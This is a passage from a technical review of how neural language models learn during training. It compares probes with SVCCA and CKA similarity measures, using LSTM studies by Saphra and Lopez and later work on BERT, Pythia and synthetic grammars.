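The link is indirect because it depends on assuming that concentrated gradients show specialised structure, that closed-class words matter early because of syntax, and that open-class words matter later because of topic. The experiment doesn't test any of these assumptions separately. In their 2019 sparsity paper, Saphra and Lopez explain the open-class trend without reference to topic, saying that open-class words are essential for predicting specific words.

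Frequency is a confound, since function words are among the most common words. The 2019 paper therefore compared 120 open-class words with 120 closed-class (function) words of similar average frequency, and the gradients of the function words were still more concentrated. Saphra and Lopez also found almost no tendency for common words to have smaller gradients overall. They offer other explanations that don't require syntax. Common words might act as prototypes around which the network groups similar words, or they might depend less on distant context.

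The formula for the gradient suggests another possibility. If $x$ is the correct next word, the gradient that the softmax step passes to h2 is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h^2} = \sum_w p(w)\, v_w - v_x$$

where $p(w)$ is the predicted probability of word $w$ and $v_w$ is the vector of softmax weights for that word. The gradient is the average vector of the words the model expected, minus the vector of the word that came. It can become more concentrated simply because the softmax weights for frequent words come to rely on fewer units. Measuring the concentration of $v_x$ itself would show how much of the trend this explains.

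### Single-word frequencies, then word pairs

A model's predictions give more direct evidence. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained a three-layer LSTM language model, a bidirectional LSTM and two transformers. They tested each model at about 200 points in training, most of them early. For each of 611 words from a checklist of children's vocabulary, they recorded when the model had covered half the distance from chance to its best performance on that word.

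The first words that all four models learned included "a", "the", "of" and "with". Frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when the models learned a word. After accounting for frequency, Chang and Bergen found that the ordinary LSTM learned function words and nouns later than verbs and adjectives. So function words come early because they are common, and their grammatical role doesn't seem to make the models learn them any sooner. This doesn't contradict the gradient results, which concern the shape of the updates, but it weakens the case that function words have a special early role.

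Chang and Bergen also compared the models' predictions with two simple distributions. A unigram distribution gives each word its overall frequency and ignores context, while a bigram distribution for an ordinary language model uses only the previous word. The predictions of all four models first moved towards the unigram distribution, then away from it while still approaching the bigram distribution, and finally away from the bigram distribution too. The early unigram stage was especially pronounced in the LSTMs.

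This is good evidence that local patterns come first, but it doesn't show that the models learn grammar first. Word-pair (bigram) statistics contain a lot of information about the next part of speech, so they could account for much of the early similarity to a part-of-speech tagger. For example, nouns and adjectives often follow "that", while prepositions rarely do. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports a similar progression in transformers, whose grammatical behaviour is closer to that of unigram and n-gram models early in training. Masked language models, which fill in hidden words, learn syntactic rules within roughly the first 20 per cent of training.

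### An artificial "either" and "or"

A network may learn short patterns before long ones without using the short ones to build the long ones. For example, it may learn that nouns follow determiners before it learns that "or" follows "either" simply because the first pattern is more frequent and spans fewer words. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* tests the stronger claim that familiar short sequences help an LSTM learn the longer patterns around them.

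Saphra and Lopez needed a way to measure whether the network treats words as a unit. In "Either Socrates is mortal or not", let $A$ be "Either" and $B$ be "Socrates is mortal". An existing method called contextual decomposition estimates how much each contributes to the hidden state, separately and together. Decompositional interdependence is the part of their joint contribution that the separate contributions don't explain:

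$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\|h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\|_2}{\|h_{A \cup B}\|_2}$$

If the contributions simply add up, the score is 0. If $A$ contributes (3, 0), $B$ contributes (0, 4) and the two together contribute (6, 8), the score is 0.5. In an LSTM trained on English, Saphra and Lopez found higher interdependence between words that were closer in the sentence's syntax tree, even among word pairs the same distance apart in the text. That result describes a trained network, so they built an artificial language to study learning.

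The language has 1,000 ordinary symbols and a corpus of one million tokens. An open symbol corresponds to "either" and a close symbol to "or", and a phrase of fixed length, called a scaffold, separates them. Saphra and Lopez compared training on a corpus where these phrases occur only between open and close symbols with training on one where the phrases are also common elsewhere.

| | Unfamiliar phrases | Familiar phrases |
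|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the rule | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different phrases inside the rule | 100 | 100 |
| Occurrences of each phrase inside the rule | 10 | 10 |
| Deliberate occurrences of each phrase elsewhere | 0 | 1,000 |
| How often the close symbol follows the phrase | 100% | about 1% |

The last row follows from the counts. A familiar phrase on its own is a poor clue to the close symbol, so the network has to use the open symbol as well. The network was a single-layer LSTM with 200 units.

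The familiar-phrase network learned to predict the close symbol faster on the phrases from training. It never learned to do so reliably on new random phrases, although the unfamiliar-phrase network did. But when Saphra and Lopez isolated the open symbol's contribution with contextual decomposition, they found that the familiar-phrase network had learned the link between the two symbols earlier. Its predictions also depended on the phrase. When phrases were eight symbols long, the probability it gave the close symbol rose substantially with each symbol it read. In the unfamiliar-phrase network, the open symbol alone was enough to produce a high probability.

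Interdependence between the open symbol and the phrase was also much higher when the phrase was familiar, and it increased throughout training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the LSTM builds the long pattern from phrases it has already learned.

### Whether the long pattern depends on the short one

Saphra and Lopez discuss another possible explanation for the difference in speed. An LSTM uses the same weights at every position, so each update combines the errors from all positions. Unpredictable symbols produce large errors, which can obscure the signal connecting the close symbol to the open one. Saphra and Lopez confirmed that familiar phrases are easier to predict and produce smaller errors. The rule could then be easier to learn even if the network did not build on the phrases to learn it.

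The two corpora may also differ outside the rule. With phrases of eight symbols, the 100,000 extra occurrences take up 800,000 tokens. If the corpus stayed at one million tokens, most of the familiar-phrase corpus was repeated material, while the other corpus was almost entirely random. The network trained on familiar phrases would then have seen far less noise throughout training.

The interdependence scores are better evidence for building, because smaller errors don't obviously explain why the network would combine the open symbol with the phrase. But memorising each complete sequence could also produce a high score. The earlier link between the open and close symbols counts against pure memorisation, although it relies on contextual decomposition, which only approximately divides credit between words and their interactions. A stronger test would train networks on the same material in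 different orders, some with the phrases before the rule and others with the phrases only after it.

The experiments show that familiar phrases can speed up the learning of a longer pattern and change how the network represents it. They give weaker evidence that the network must learn the short pattern first. It is unclear how well the result carries over to English, where phrases are predictable partly because of their grammar, not only because a network has memorised them.

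"Bottom-up" is used here as in parsing, where small phrases combine into larger ones, and does not mean that layers settle in order from the input upwards. The artificial-language network had only one recurrent layer, so it could not show an order between recurrent layers. A two-layer network whose upper layer settles first could also still build long phrases from short ones.

Saphra suggests in the thesis that this process might explain why LSTMs learn parts of speech before topic, but acknowledges that there is no causal evidence for this. Testing it would require interfering with the use of short phrases and checking whether the order of learning changes.

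### Scaffolding or gradient starvation

In 2019, Saphra and Lopez left open whether learning parts of speech early helps a network learn meaning by acting as a scaffold or hinders it through gradient starvation.

The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the image-brightening experiment. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the mechanism with a simpler task, in which a network with 500 hidden units separates two classes of points on a plane. The network normally used both horizontal and vertical position, but it ignored vertical position when a slight shift of the points made horizontal position enough to separate the classes.

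The cross-entropy loss causes this. In a two-class task, the gradient on the network's output score is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives to the right answer. If an easy feature raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient becomes 50 times smaller, which leaves little signal for learning anything else.

This mechanism should be much weaker in a language model. Suppose that knowing the next word is a noun raises the probability of "house" from 0.0001 to 0.001. One minus the probability falls only from 0.9999 to 0.999, so nearly all the gradient for distinguishing "house" from other nouns remains. Learning part of speech is therefore unlikely to starve topic of gradient in this way. Starvation is more plausible for features that largely duplicate part of speech, such as a semantic distinction between entities and events. Features could also compete for a layer's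 limited units, which is a different mechanism.

The artificial-language results partly support scaffolding, because familiar phrases helped the network learn the link between the symbols sooner, whereas starvation would predict slower learning. However, the same network failed on new phrases, so relying on familiar ones kept it from learning a more general rule.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) found a similar mixture in BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. During normal training, some of its attention heads (components that bring in information from other words) come to focus on grammatically related words. This structure appeared abruptly, shortly before a jump in the model's grammatical ability. To test whether the structure was necessary for the jump, they added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised such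 attention. The table shows the results after 100,000 updates, averaged over three runs. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the grammatical sentence, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 0.75 |

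Chen and colleagues found that penalising syntactic attention throughout training reduced grammatical ability, which suggests that later learning depends on this attention. Penalising it only briefly at the start slightly improved the loss, which suggests that it also competes with other useful strategies, but the improvement was no longer significant after longer training. The effect of the permanent penalty is harder to interpret, because that model was still working under the constraint when they tested it.

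These results make it doubtful that scaffolding and competition are mutually exclusive, since the same structure can help with one ability and delay another. They don't settle the question for Saphra and Lopez's network, because they concern attention to related words in BERT rather than part of speech in an LSTM.

### Grammars made of smaller grammars

Formal grammars let researchers track the parts of a language separately. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained language models on context-free grammars, which generate sequences by repeatedly replacing symbols according to fixed rules. Such a grammar can contain subgrammars that generate parts of a sequence. One of their languages joins simple arithmetic expressions, strings such as "aacbb" with equal numbers of a's and b's, and runs of the letter x.

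Schulz and colleagues proved that the model's avoidable loss, the part above the language's own unpredictability, equals the sum of the losses on the subgrammars and any fixed strings between them. This let them track each part's contribution during training. The models' losses on all the subgrammars fell in parallel, so the models did not master the simpler parts first.

The theorem does not imply this result, because a total can fall while its parts improve one at a time. Schulz and colleagues show that a model learns subgrammars in parallel if an update that improves one never makes another worse. They believe their models meet this condition, perhaps because even these small networks have more capacity than the grammars need, but they did not test it.

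The finding counts against a general rule that networks learn simple parts before complex ones. It conflicts less directly with the work on LSTMs, because a simple subgrammar can generate long strings, such as a run of x's, and a model may still learn pairs of neighbouring symbols first within every subgrammar. Schulz and colleagues contrast their result with that of Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), whose transformers learned in stages, using context from further back as the training data grew. That study used grammars without recursion and had the models predict only the last symbol.

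Schulz and colleagues studied only transformers, with one to four layers, and left recurrent networks, including LSTMs, to future work. A transformer can attend directly to an earlier symbol, but an LSTM has to carry information through every intervening step, so parallel learning in transformers does not guarantee parallel learning in LSTMs.

Schulz and colleagues also tested whether learning part of a language first helps, by training some models on a single subgrammar before the full language. With the total number of epochs fixed, this pretraining sometimes lowered the final loss of two-layer models, but not of four-layer models.

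A model could reach a low loss without learning the general rule. In a language of nested parentheses, a small transformer predicted the next symbol well after long sequences with little nesting, but its errors grew as the nesting became deeper, even though the correct probabilities were the same in both cases. Like the LSTM that needed familiar phrases, the transformer had learned the common combinations without fully learning the rule that generates them.

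## Probes and similarity scores applied to the same training run

Saphra and Lopez tried tracking their language model with probes before comparing it with taggers. The probe curves were nearly flat, so they concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a network learns, and therefore relied on similarity scores for the rest of the study. But a flat curve can be a correct result, and later work suggests that probes and similarity scores measure different things.

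### The 2019 experiment

Saphra and Lopez took their probe from a study of machine translation by Belinkov and colleagues. The probe is a ReLU layer followed by a softmax, trained to predict a label from a frozen hidden state. They trained new probes at each checkpoint, one set to predict the current tag and another to predict the next tag.

They describe the resulting curves as "relatively stable" over training. Over the same epochs, the model's loss fell, and the SVCCA similarity between each layer and its final state changed substantially. They reason that the hidden states must have been changing in ways that improved the model's predictions, so a method that shows almost no change must be missing the improvement.

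They gave several other reasons for preferring similarity scores:

- A probe may memorise which tag usually goes with each word, which would exaggerate how much the language model has learned.
- One tagger serves every checkpoint, and the comparison text needs no labels.
- The similarity experiments ran in hours and the probe experiments in days.
- SVCCA compares an LSTM layer with another LSTM layer. A feedforward probe may fail to read information that only a recurrent layer could interpret, and its success depends partly on its own design.

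The difference in running time depends partly on the implementation. For coarse parts of speech, a probe needs hidden states for 665,000 training tokens, 97,000 validation tokens and 191,000 test tokens, while SVCCA needs them only for the test tokens, a fifth of the total. Saphra and Lopez also reran the language model on every pass of the probe through its training text. They could have avoided this by storing the hidden states, which would take up about half a gigabyte per layer for the training tokens, with 200 units per layer.

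The similarity score also depends on the tagger's design, and would change if the tagger had two layers, a different width or a different training corpus. Using an LSTM tagger makes the comparison more natural, but the result still depends on a second network that the researchers chose.

### Random vectors and the amount of probe data

The objection about memorisation is based on experiments with random vectors. Saphra and Lopez write that with enough training examples, a probe often does better on random embeddings than on any layer of a trained network. They cite Zhang and Bowman's *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), but its results are less extreme.

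Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs on several tasks, including language modelling and translation, and probed them for parts of speech in newspaper text. They also probed an untrained LSTM with random weights, and repeated each probe with 10 per cent and 1 per cent of the labelled sentences. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy. Both language models in the table were trained on 63 million sentences.

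| Input to the probe | All labels | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each word's most frequent tag) | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Random embeddings | 90.2% | 88.3% | 79.1% |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| Forward language model, first layer | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| Bidirectional language model, better layer | 96.9% | 96.1% | 94.8% |

With all the labels, random embeddings matched trained embeddings but fell well short of the best recurrent layers. They beat some trained layers, mostly from networks trained to reproduce their input or predict a neighbouring sentence. Saphra's thesis repeats the stronger claim, citing both Zhang and Bowman and a 2020 paper that Saphra co-wrote.

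The untrained LSTM did well because its hidden states retain a lot of detail about neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman trained other probes to identify those words and found that they did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. A probe with plenty of labelled text can therefore memorise combinations of words and their tags. A few hundred labelled sentences contain too few combinations for this, and the untrained network then scores below even the most-frequent-tag baseline.

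The size of a probe's training set may help explain the flat curves. With all the labels, the forward language model is less than 2 percentage points ahead of the untrained network, but with 1 per cent of them it is almost 19 points ahead. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of training, because the untrained network has the advantage of reading in both directions. Even so, a probe with a large training set leaves little room for a curve to rise. If Saphra and Lopez trained their probes on the same labelled text as their taggers, each probe had between 665,000 and 943,000 tokens, much closer to the full data set in this comparison than to the smallest one.

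A smaller labelled set might therefore have made the probe more sensitive and taken less work. The amount of labelled data would then affect when the curve rises, but plotting several curves with different amounts of data would show both whether a label can be recovered and how easily.

### When a flat curve is correct

The loss can keep falling while a part-of-speech probe's accuracy stays flat, even if the probe is working correctly. Predicting the next word's tag is only part of predicting the word. Once the model predicts tags as well as it can, it can improve further only by choosing better among the nouns or among the verbs.

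The first checkpoint also came late, after 227 million tokens. In the BERT models that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed, part-of-speech scores reached 90 per cent of their final value within roughly 10,000 updates, or 133 million word pieces. An LSTM may take longer than a transformer, but a probe could easily have recovered part of speech before Saphra and Lopez's first checkpoint.

Real progress can also look small when accuracy is near its ceiling. For example, a rise from 92 to 94 per cent removes a quarter of the errors. This matters most for current-tag probes, because giving each word its most frequent tag already produces about 90 per cent accuracy in Zhang and Bowman's data.

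Two hypothetical cases show how much a probe's results and a similarity score can differ. In both, every SVCCA correlation is 0 or 1, and at each checkpoint SVCCA keeps 50 directions and the researcher trains a new probe.

In the first case, five directions carry part of speech and stay fixed between two checkpoints, while new, unrelated directions replace the other 45. SVCCA between the checkpoints is

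$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 45 \times 0}{50} = 0.10$$

The layer has changed almost completely, but a probe that reads the five fixed directions performs exactly as before. Both measurements are correct. The flat probe curve does not show that the whole layer has stopped changing.

In the second case, a single direction carries a binary feature, such as whether a quotation is still open. An unrelated direction replaces it, while the other 49 stay the same. SVCCA is now

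$$\frac{49 \times 1 + 1 \times 0}{50} = 0.98$$

If no other direction carries the feature, a probe's accuracy on it falls to chance, which is 50 per cent for a feature with two equally common values. A researcher who looked only at the similarity curve would probably conclude that the layer had settled, although it had lost the feature.

Saphra and Lopez's results look more like the first case, but the information about tags might instead have moved to new directions that a retrained probe could read equally well. Applying the first checkpoint's probe to later checkpoints without retraining would test this. If the probe kept working, the directions it reads had stayed largely the same. If it failed while newly trained probes succeeded, the information had moved.

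A disagreement like the second case also appears in real models, although this example involves prompts rather than training. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined how language models respond to different kinds of system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Across 14 models, a linear probe identified the kind of prompt from the hidden states with at least 85 per cent accuracy at every layer, compared with 21 per cent by chance. CKA between the conditions ranged from 0.88 to 1.0 and stayed near 1.0 for safety instructions.

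The paper concludes that the models encode safety instructions without restructuring their computation in response. The probe results support the claim about encoding. CKA gives weaker support for the claim about computation, because it largely ignores low-variance directions. Testing whether the models act on the instructions requires looking at their outputs.

### Similarity as average agreement between decoders

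The disagreement between probes and similarity scores has a mathematical explanation. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved that CKA and a version of CCA are averages over many probes.

Let $X$ be a centred activation matrix with $M$ tokens, and let $z$ be a column with one target number per token. A linear decoder predicts $z$ as $Xw$, where $w$ holds its weights on the units. The best weights maximise the match between prediction and target, minus a penalty:

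$$\frac{1}{M} z^\top X w - \frac{1}{2} w^\top G(X)\, w \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad w^* = \frac{1}{M}\, G(X)^{-1} X^\top z$$

The matrix $G(X)$ determines what the penalty discourages. If $G(X)$ is the covariance matrix of $X$, the solution is ordinary linear regression, which can use a low-variance direction as freely as a high-variance one. If $G(X)$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the penalty discourages large weights. Reading a low-variance direction requires large weights, so this decoder relies mostly on high-variance directions.

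Now train a decoder with weights $v^*$ on a second layer, $Y$, for the same target. The dot product of the two sets of predictions measures how far the decoders agree. With the covariance penalty, and $N$ units in each layer, averaging over many targets gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*, Yv^* \rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*, Xw^* \rangle \; \mathbb{E}\langle Yv^*, Yv^* \rangle}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i^2$$

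where the $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations. The right-hand side is the mean squared canonical correlation. With the penalty on large weights, the same average is linear CKA. SVCCA averages correlations without squaring them, so the formula does not apply to it exactly, but in the two 50-direction cases squaring makes no difference because every correlation is 0 or 1.

An average over tasks does not determine the result for any particular task. In the first case, the average agreement between two decoders for a random target is only 0.10, but the decoders for part of speech agree perfectly. In the second, the average is 0.98, but a decoder can't recover the lost feature from the later layer.

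The tasks in the average also differ from linguistic tasks, because the theorem assumes that the targets for different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two occurrences of "house" therefore receive unrelated targets, as they would with shuffled labels. Real tags are correlated across tokens, since "house" is nearly always a noun and every word in an article has the same topic. Harvey and colleagues discuss relaxing the assumption, but the standard measures correspond to the version with uncorrelated targets.

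They also define a best-case and a worst-case score, using the targets on which the decoders agree most and least. In its basic form, the worst-case score would not help find a lost feature in Saphra and Lopez's data. Two layers of 200 units can represent only a tiny part of all possible patterns over 191,000 tokens, so there is always some target that neither layer can represent. The minimum score is therefore never above 0, even for two identical layers.

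Harvey and colleagues suggest that studies with a specific hypothesis could compare decoders for one fixed task. For example, a researcher could train a linear decoder to identify nouns at each of two checkpoints, then compare the decoders' predictions on the same tokens. This would test for a known property, as a probe does, and also measure whether two layers represent it in compatible ways. Unlike SVCCA, it would require labels to train the decoders.

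Their theory assumes linear regression, so it does not cover Saphra and Lopez's probe, which has a hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a probe can extract information that no linear decoder can, and CCA could miss that information even on average.

Similar decoding also does not imply similar computation. Harvey and colleagues ask what a layer's geometry reveals about its function, and their first answer is "Potentially, not very much." They cite experiments by Maheswaranathan and colleagues in which recurrent networks of different designs solved the same task with similar dynamics but different geometry. A low similarity score between the language model and the tagger therefore does not rule out that they handle part of speech in much the same way.

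### Measuring the angle between probes

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues combined the two approaches by comparing the probes themselves across checkpoints. Each probe is a linear map with one column of weights per class, and these columns span the subspace of the model's activations that best separates the classes. If that subspace rotates between two checkpoints, the probe uses different directions to predict the label, even if its accuracy stays the same.

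They studied five BERT training runs with different starting weights, using 58 checkpoints from each, and trained probes for nine tasks. This gave 2,610 probes, for which they calculated three quantities. The first was the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes. The second was codelength, which also accounts for how complex the probe has to be:

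$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[\sum_{x,y} \log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \gamma)$$

The formula measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the labels using a probe $\theta$. The second is the number of bits needed to send the probe, measured by how far the distribution of its weights, $\beta$, departs from a default distribution $\gamma$ that favours weights near zero. A label that the model encodes consistently takes fewer bits. Two checkpoints can therefore have the same F1 score even though the label is easier to read from one of them.

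The third quantity was the angle between the subspaces of two probes. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ are the cosines of the angles between them. CCA uses the same calculation, but here the rows are units instead of tokens, so the two probes can come from different texts with different labels. SVCCA and PWCCA were not used because they need both networks to process the same input.

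| Measure | Result for the BERT runs |
|---|---|
| F1, before training | Above 60% for part of speech and for coreference |
| F1, 1,000 to 10,000 updates | Steep rise; part of speech and topic pass 90% of their final scores by about 10,000 |
| Codelength, after 10,000 updates | Part of speech continues to become easier to read |
| Angle between successive checkpoints, 1,000 to 10,000 updates | About 45° |
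| Angle between successive checkpoints, end of training | 5 to 20° |
| Angle between runs with different starting weights | More than 80° |

For part of speech, F1 had almost stopped rising by 10,000 updates, but the codelength kept falling and the subspace kept turning. These results show that accuracy can miss changes in how a network represents a label, as Saphra and Lopez argued, but that probes can detect such changes through other measures.

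The order of learning is less consistent with the tagger results. In BERT, the topic probe reached 90 per cent of its final score about as early as the part-of-speech probe did, while in Saphra and Lopez's LSTM, similarity to the topic tagger rose throughout training. The difference could come from the studies' different topic labels or from BERT's ability to read the words on both sides of a position. It could also come from the measures, since a probe may be able to detect a topic from individual words early on, even if the layer as a whole comes to resemble a topic tagger only later.

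The angles also need careful interpretation because they depend on the numbering of the units, which is arbitrary across runs with different starting weights. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of this type of BERT model, two unrelated subspaces of 17 dimensions typically have angles of about 81°. An angle above 80° between runs may therefore reflect little more than mismatched numbering. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues treat it as a sign of high dissimilarity, but SVCCA would be a better test because it ignores the numbering. The researchers also found that the depth at which the probes located each kind of information varied little between runs, so the runs shared some organisation.

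The units keep the same numbering throughout a run, so the angles between probes from different checkpoints are more meaningful. But early checkpoints are about 700 updates apart on average and later ones about 70,000, so the small late angles build up over far more training. A probe's direction can also change when the model doesn't, if several directions carry the same information and the probe happens to rely on different ones. Training two probes on the same checkpoint would show how large this effect is.

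The learning rate does not fully explain the angles, because some of the larger changes happened while it was low and some of the smaller ones while it was high. This is useful to know, as some features of Saphra and Lopez's curves closely follow cuts to the learning rate. Still, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their study as correlational and recommend interventions to study a particular task.

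### The same measures on fifty training runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the three measures to a much larger collection of models. Saphra and Müller-Eberstein are among the authors. The collection contains ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the runs differ in their starting weights and in the order of their data.

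F1 and codelength began to improve at around 1,000 updates and had mostly levelled off by 10,000, although F1 was less stable in the smallest models. The angle between successive checkpoints instead grew until about 1,000 updates, stayed level until about 10,000, and then shrank to around 20° by the end of training. The pattern was similar across model sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

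van der Wal and colleagues found no direct correlation between the angle and either of the other measures. Large early turns accompanied improvements, but in the smallest model, small late turns sometimes accompanied a decline. A large change in a representation is therefore not necessarily progress, and a small one is not necessarily harmless. This is a problem for any argument that a method must track learning better because its curve moves more.

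*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of measure, but at different stages. It studies whether models can identify who did what to whom in a sentence. It trains a probe on the frozen pretrained model, then fine-tunes the whole model and uses CKA after each epoch to measure how far the model has drifted from its pretrained state. This separates what the model already represented from what fine-tuning changed, but it does not give probe and similarity curves over the same checkpoints.

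### A curve that moved for the wrong reason

A more recent attempt to improve on probe accuracy shows how a sensitive measure can mislead. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a transformer language model. A linear probe learned to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy, averaged over the layers, reached 94 per cent after 4,000 updates and was 95 per cent after 36,000.

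To look for changes while the probe's accuracy was flat, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the hidden states and recorded how much was needed to push accuracy below 60 per cent. This noise level fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between 4,000 and 36,000 updates, while accuracy without the added noise barely changed. On its own, the fall suggests that the model's representation of moral language was becoming much more fragile.

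Most of the change in the measure came from the scale of the activations. The same amount of noise distorts a vector with small entries more than one with large entries. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the noise to match the typical size of each layer's activations, the curve was nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0. The original measure had changed far more than accuracy did, but mostly for reasons unrelated to moral language.

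Changing a layer's overall scale does not affect the SVCCA score, but other incidental changes can, such as keeping a different number of directions under the 99 per cent rule.

The noise measure still had some use after its scale was corrected. In a separate experiment, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on unrelated prose. Probe accuracy ended between 74 and 75 per cent in all three cases. On the corrected scale, the copy trained on repeated statements tolerated less noise than the other two, scoring 1.37 compared with 1.75 and 1.87. The correction removed about two thirds of the original difference, and the remaining difference was barely statistically distinguishable from zero.

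The study's results also suggest that probes can be misleading about the order in which a model learns. Four probes reached 70 per cent accuracy after 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 6,000 updates. This order matched how well a simple classifier using only word counts could separate each data set. A label may therefore appear early in a probe curve because individual words are enough to predict it. The same could apply to part of speech, which the current word often determines.

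### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Saphra and Lopez mention translation systems that often produced the wrong tense even though a probe could recover the correct one from their hidden states. They present similarity scores as a different way to define what it means to encode a property. But two networks can be similar along directions that one of them never uses, so a language model's similarity to a part-of-speech tagger doesn't prove that it uses parts of speech either.

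Saphra acknowledges part of this problem in the thesis. Networks tend to be more accurate when they more closely resemble the same architecture trained from different starting weights, but whether they are also more accurate when they more closely resemble a tagger was "yet to be seen". Saphra calls such a result essential for confirming that similarity analysis avoids a known flaw of probes, which is that their accuracy does not track model quality.

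The 2019 curves alone could not settle this, because almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated, whether or not they are related. The pattern also varied by layer, and in the embedding layer similarity to the taggers fell while the language model improved. A better test would compare many finished language models and check whether those closer to a tagger have a lower loss, after accounting for their size and training data.

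*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) made a comparison of this kind for probes. It measured how well probes could recover sentence structure from language models and whether this predicted the models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. The syntax probes did not predict this preference, even for subject-verb agreement, which seems to depend directly on sentence structure. Some probes for other information did. This suggests that the flaw Saphra describes is real, but it does not show that tagger similarity would do any better.

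Comparing a probe's result with the model's own output at the same checkpoint can help show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows 32 checkpoints of several transformer language models on tasks with one correct and one incorrect answer, including subject-verb agreement. A probe tests whether the hidden state contains the answer, and the model's choice tests whether its output layer can use it. The same comparison would be easy in an LSTM, where the softmax step takes h2 directly as input.

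A stronger approach estimates how the output changes when part of the hidden state changes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this with a crosscoder, which learns a common set of features from several checkpoints so that researchers can follow each feature over training. The paper then estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's performance on a task. One comparison covers checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens.

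The last two checkpoints performed equally well and shared most of the important features. But many other features mattered mainly at one of the two, so the model was still changing how it solved the task after its performance had levelled off. This supports Saphra and Lopez's suspicion that a model can keep changing while its performance curve is flat. Unlike SVCCA, the method also connects the change to the model's output, although that connection depends on the quality of the crosscoder's features and of the estimate of their effects.

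The table compares the methods for tracking a property such as part of speech during training.

| Method | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | A label becoming recoverable or being lost, even if it depends on one direction | Changes in how the network represents the label, especially once accuracy is near its ceiling |
| Probe codelength | A label becoming easier to read after accuracy has levelled off | A move to different directions that are equally easy to read |
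| Angle between probes | A change in the directions from which a probe reads the label | Similarity between networks whose units do not correspond |
| SVCCA with the layer's final state | Broad change in a layer, without any labels | The loss of a single feature, and which properties the change affects |
| SVCCA with a tagger | Growing or shrinking resemblance to a network trained on the label | Information that the language model arranges differently from the tagger |
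| **Not shown by any of these alone** | Whether the model uses the information | Whether learning one property helps or delays another |

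## Tests of the similarity measures where the right answer is known

Nobody independently knows what Saphra and Lopez's network had learned at each epoch, so their curves cannot show whether SVCCA is right. Other researchers have tested similarity measures on cases where they knew the answer or had good reason to expect one. They built layers that share a fixed number of directions, paired layers that ought to match, and altered networks in known ways. Most of these tests came after the LSTM studies, and few include SVCCA itself, so we often have to work out its behaviour from its formula.

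### Layers built from signal and noise

Morcos and colleagues used artificial layers that mixed shared directions with weaker independent noise. PWCCA recovered the shared part best, followed by SVCCA and then the plain average. The 99 per cent rule explains why SVCCA ranked second. Each shared direction had a variance of 1, while each noise direction had a variance of 0.01 if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

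With 20 shared directions and 180 noise directions, the noise makes up about 8 per cent of the variance. The rule can discard only 1 per cent of the variance, so most of the noise directions stay and lower the average. With 120 shared directions and 80 noise directions, the noise makes up 0.7 per cent, so the rule drops all of it and SVCCA is close to 1.

SVCCA therefore works well in this test only when the total noise falls below the threshold. In an LSTM, a similarity curve could rise because the noise drops below the threshold, even if the layer gains no new shared direction.

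A second test by Morcos and colleagues used a simple recurrent network that received no input and only rotated its hidden state at each step, so every state contained the same information. CCA rated the states as highly similar, while cosine and Euclidean distance largely did not. This supports using a CCA measure to compare a language model with a tagger, since the two networks could easily hold the same information in rotated form.

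### Matching the layers of two networks

Two networks with the same design and training data, but different starting weights, should develop similar layers in the same order. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* used this expectation to test similarity measures. For each layer of one network, it found the most similar layer of the other and counted how often the two layers had the same position.

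The test covered ten small image classifiers and ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The transformer results are ranges because the researchers took activations at four points in each sublayer.

| Measure | Image classifiers | Translation transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |
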